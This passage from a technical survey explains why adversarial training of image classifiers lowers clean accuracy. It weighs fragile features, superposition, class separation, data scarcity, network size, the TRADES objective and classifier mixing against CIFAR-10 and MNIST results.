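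This is strong evidence that fragile features exist and that networks use them, but it does not show that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile. They also say that adversarial examples may have other causes.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how many adversarial examples use fragile features. They compared each attacked network with four others trained in the same way from different random starting weights. A perturbation that also changes the other networks' predictions has probably altered a feature they share. The paper uses the term "adversarial bug" for a perturbation that does not affect the others and so exploits a blind spot of one network. On ordinary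 CIFAR-10 networks, a sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs at very small budgets, but most used shared features at larger budgets.

The two kinds also behave differently when the image changes slightly. At 16/255, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Examples built not to fool other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct label. Adversarial training protected networks against both kinds, so its benefit cannot come only from removing fragile features.

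Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on it gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. By their measure, the supposedly robust images still contained fragile features.

A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose the direction for "wheel" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 20 other directions. An attacker who raises each of the other features by 0.1 then raises the reading for "wheel" by 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 without adding a wheel. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents this as a rival to the account of Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial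 Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

The two accounts may describe the same process. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tests adversarial training on artificial data in which each feature is robust or fragile by design. Training dropped exactly the fragile features, which left fewer features to store and so less overlap. Natural images, however, have no known division into robust and fragile features.

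### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that standard image data do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels and compared it with 2ε. If two images are more than 2ε apart, the ε-balls around them do not overlap, so no perturbed image could have come from both.

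| Data | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

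They then prove that a perfect classifier exists whenever all possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unchanged input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

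This classifier requires every possible member of each class, but a real training set contains only a sample. A new photograph of a cat may be 0.22 from the nearest training image of a dog and 0.30 from the nearest training image of a cat. The nearest training image then gives the wrong label, even though the classes are separate. Separation means that a robust rule can fit the known images, but it is little help in finding a rule that will be right on new ones.

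Yang and colleagues use separation to answer Tsipras and colleagues, whose model has overlapping normal distributions. However, a finite sample from that model would pass the same distance test. In a sample of 60,000 inputs with the values used above, the closest two inputs with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, at least 25 times the 2ε of 0.16. The theorem still holds for that model, so measured distances cannot rule out a conflict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution.

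Human vision is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists, at least where ε is small enough that people do not notice the change. Training may still not find one. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* studies a problem much like that of Tsipras and colleagues and proves that it has a stable solution, in which the classifier ignores the fragile features. But if the attacker and learner take turns making their best response, they may never reach that solution. With ε = 2η, for example, the attacker reverses the fragile features, the learner then gives them negative weight, and the attacker shifts them back. In practice, adversarial training takes small steps instead of full best responses, so it may avoid this cycle.

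### Too few training examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In its model, an input with label y = ±1 is yθ\* plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The vector θ\* has length √d, and σ is proportional to d^(1/4). A single example is enough to learn a linear classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For a perturbation budget ε that stays fixed as d grows, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 99% worst-case accuracy, and no learning method can reduce that number by more than a factor of about log d.

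The difference follows from the formula for a linear model's worst-case margin. The learner averages y × x over n examples to get weights w, so each weight has an error of about σ/√n. On a clean input these errors largely cancel because their signs are random. The attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which sums absolute values, so the errors add up to about εdσ/√n. The clean margin is about d, so the attack stays harmless only if n is well above ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. With enough examples the errors become negligible and the classifier is both accurate and robust, unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

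The extra data requirement depends on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues also analyse inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, much like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each perturbed coordinate back to +1 or −1 removes the attack and needs only one example. This may explain why robustness is much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

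A shortage of data can also explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that extra training examples can increase a model's error even when every label is correct. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the learner picks the smallest weights, by sum of squares, that fit the data. From the example (0, 0, 1) with value 1, it learns the weights (0, 0, 1). Adding the correct example (1, 1, 0) with value 1 changes them to (½, ½, 1). The weight on x₁ is now closer to its true value of 1, but the weight on x₂ is ½ instead of 0. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to ¼ × 11 = 2.75. Enough further examples would correct the weight on x₂.

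Their remedy, robust self-training, uses an ordinary network to label unlabelled images, then adversarially trains a second network on these and the original images. For a version of their linear problem with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that the clean error does not rise and that the gap is zero. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 under 20-step PGD, with 500,000 unlabelled images.

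| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | Under PGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% | 94.4 |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% | 41.5 |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% | 28.6 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% | 96.1 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% | 33.3 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% | 26.6 |

The extra images raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network. The gap in clean accuracy between it and a network trained ordinarily on the same images shrank from 7.9 to 4.6 points. Ordinary self-training gained no robustness, so the extra images improve robustness only if training also uses perturbations.

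### Networks that are too small

A robust decision boundary can need a more complicated shape than an accurate one. Take two points of class A at (0, 1) and (4, 1), and one point of class B at (2, 0.5). A horizontal line at height 0.75 separates the classes. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5, each point can land anywhere in a square with sides of length 1 centred on its original position. B's square reaches up to height 1, and the A squares on either side reach down to 0.5, so no straight line can separate the A squares from B's, although a bent one can.

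Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST at ε = 0.3. They started with a network of two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The loss remaining after PGD training fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, their wide network also lost less clean accuracy to adversarial training than their narrow one. A conflict within the data would not depend on network size in this way unless both networks were still far from the best possible trade-off.

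Raghunathan and colleagues reply that modern networks can fit even randomly labelled training images, so they are large enough to represent a robust rule for the training set. Larger networks may still find rules that work better on new images.

### The training objective

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

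**worst-case error = clean error + boundary error**

Boundary error is the share of inputs that are correctly classified but lie within ε of the decision boundary, so it equals the accuracy gap. This identity holds for every classifier, so it doesn't explain why the gap exists, but it allows training to weigh natural error against boundary error.

Accuracy on clean inputs can conflict with accuracy under attack. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the label alternates in stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every input under attack, because an allowed perturbation can always move the input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The perturbations in this example move inputs to where the other label is correct, which a well-chosen set S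 of allowed perturbations should not permit.

Their training method, TRADES, minimises

**L(θ, x, y) + β × max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ))**

Here f gives the class probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of clean to perturbed probabilities, weighted by the clean ones. *SORA* (2026) follows the usual CIFAR-10 setting of β = 6 with ten PGD steps. The search has to start from a slightly perturbed image because D is at its minimum at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero.

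One possible two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one, for an ordinary loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.23. A more cautious model gives 0.7 and 0.6, for a loss of 0.36 and a divergence of 0.02. With β = 1, the totals are 0.33 and 0.38, so training favours the confident model. With β = 6, they are 1.46 and 0.49, so training favours the cautious one.

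Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on a CIFAR-10 network, using 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031.

| β | Clean | Under PGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, but raising it from 1 to 5 gains only about one. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.56 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.25 points.

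Such a curve describes one training method, not a limit on all classifiers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, raising β from 1 to 3 increased clean accuracy from 84.96% to 85.55% and robust accuracy from 43.66% to 46.63%. Changing the loss function can also improve both. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports that its loss beat TRADES on CIFAR-100 by 2.54 points of clean accuracy and 1.12 points of robust accuracy with the same architecture. The training objective therefore causes some of the gap, but gains of this size leave most of it.

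Another way to adjust the balance is to train partly on clean images. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of each CIFAR-10 training batch clean, clean accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72% and robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws a different budget for each training example and varies how often the budget is zero. Doubling the weight on clean examples raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and its accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. For a wider network, the same change raised clean accuracy by 0.37 points but lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 1.64 points.

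### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

A developer can also leave both kinds of training alone and combine two finished networks. If g gives the class probabilities of an accurate network and h those of a robust one, the mixture is

**(1 − α) × g(x) + α × h(x)**

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.75. On a difficult clean image, h might give the correct class 0.35 and a rival 0.45, while g gives them 0.98 and 0.01. The mixture gives the correct class 0.51 and the rival 0.34, so g corrects the mistake. Under attack, g might put all its probability on the wrong class while h still gives the correct one 0.7 and the wrong one 0.2. The mixture then gives 0.53 and 0.40, so h keeps the label right.

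Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, g's probability for a wrong class can exceed its probability for the correct class by at most 1. The mixture is therefore certain to be right whenever h's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is one-third here. The method works best when h has high confidence on the images it classifies correctly and low confidence on those it misclassifies.

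The adaptive smoothing models on the RobustBench leaderboard use another network to choose α for each input. On CIFAR-100, the stronger one has about 10 points more clean accuracy than the adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 and about 4 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. Its gap is 14 points larger, but by the earlier calculation, it makes fewer errors overall unless attackers alter more than about 72% of the inputs. Mixing gives users better options but does not remove the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, because an attacker can still cause errors on images where h was not confident.

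### Where the predictions differ

In October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still cited both a conflict in the data and fragile features as explanations for the loss of clean accuracy. Several observations help distinguish the possible causes.

The drop in clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows if it comes from having too few examples, but persist if the data contain an unavoidable conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it shrank on CIFAR-10 as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were few, especially on MNIST, and hurt it when they were plentiful. The two results are compatible if the drop first grows and then shrinks as examples are added. Raghunathan and colleagues describe theoretical work from 2020 that predicts this pattern for small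 perturbations. Neither experiment could follow the trend beyond the full datasets.

If networks are too small, or if training fails to optimise its objective, a network should do badly under attack even on its training images. Accuracy on those images under attack tests both explanations. Yang and colleagues measured the following on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD.

| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | PGD, training images | PGD, test images |
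|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 96.60% | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

Without dropout, both networks withstood the attack on more than 90% of their training images but on fewer than half of the test images, so their main difficulty was generalisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation, helped TRADES but slightly lowered adversarial training's robust accuracy, to 43.07%. The poor generalisation fits a shortage of data, but it does not rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness, because a large network could also memorise a finite sample from the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the two conflict.

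The effect of robust training on clean accuracy also depends on S. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Any conflict between robust and clean accuracy must therefore come from particular perturbations, such as small changes to every pixel value, that reverse signals a network would otherwise use. A gap of 21 points still remained, so robust training can leave a gap even when it does not lower clean accuracy.

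The leading CIFAR-10 models show the same separation under ℓ∞ attacks. Their clean accuracy is now close to that of an ordinary network, but attacks still make them lose about a fifth of their correct answers. Clean and robust accuracy have both risen since 2018, so the earlier models cannot have been at the limit of an unavoidable trade-off. It is harder to tell whether today's models are near such a limit. The fitted ceiling of about 90% suggests that some error would remain even with unlimited data, but part of that error comes from perturbed images that people also misread.
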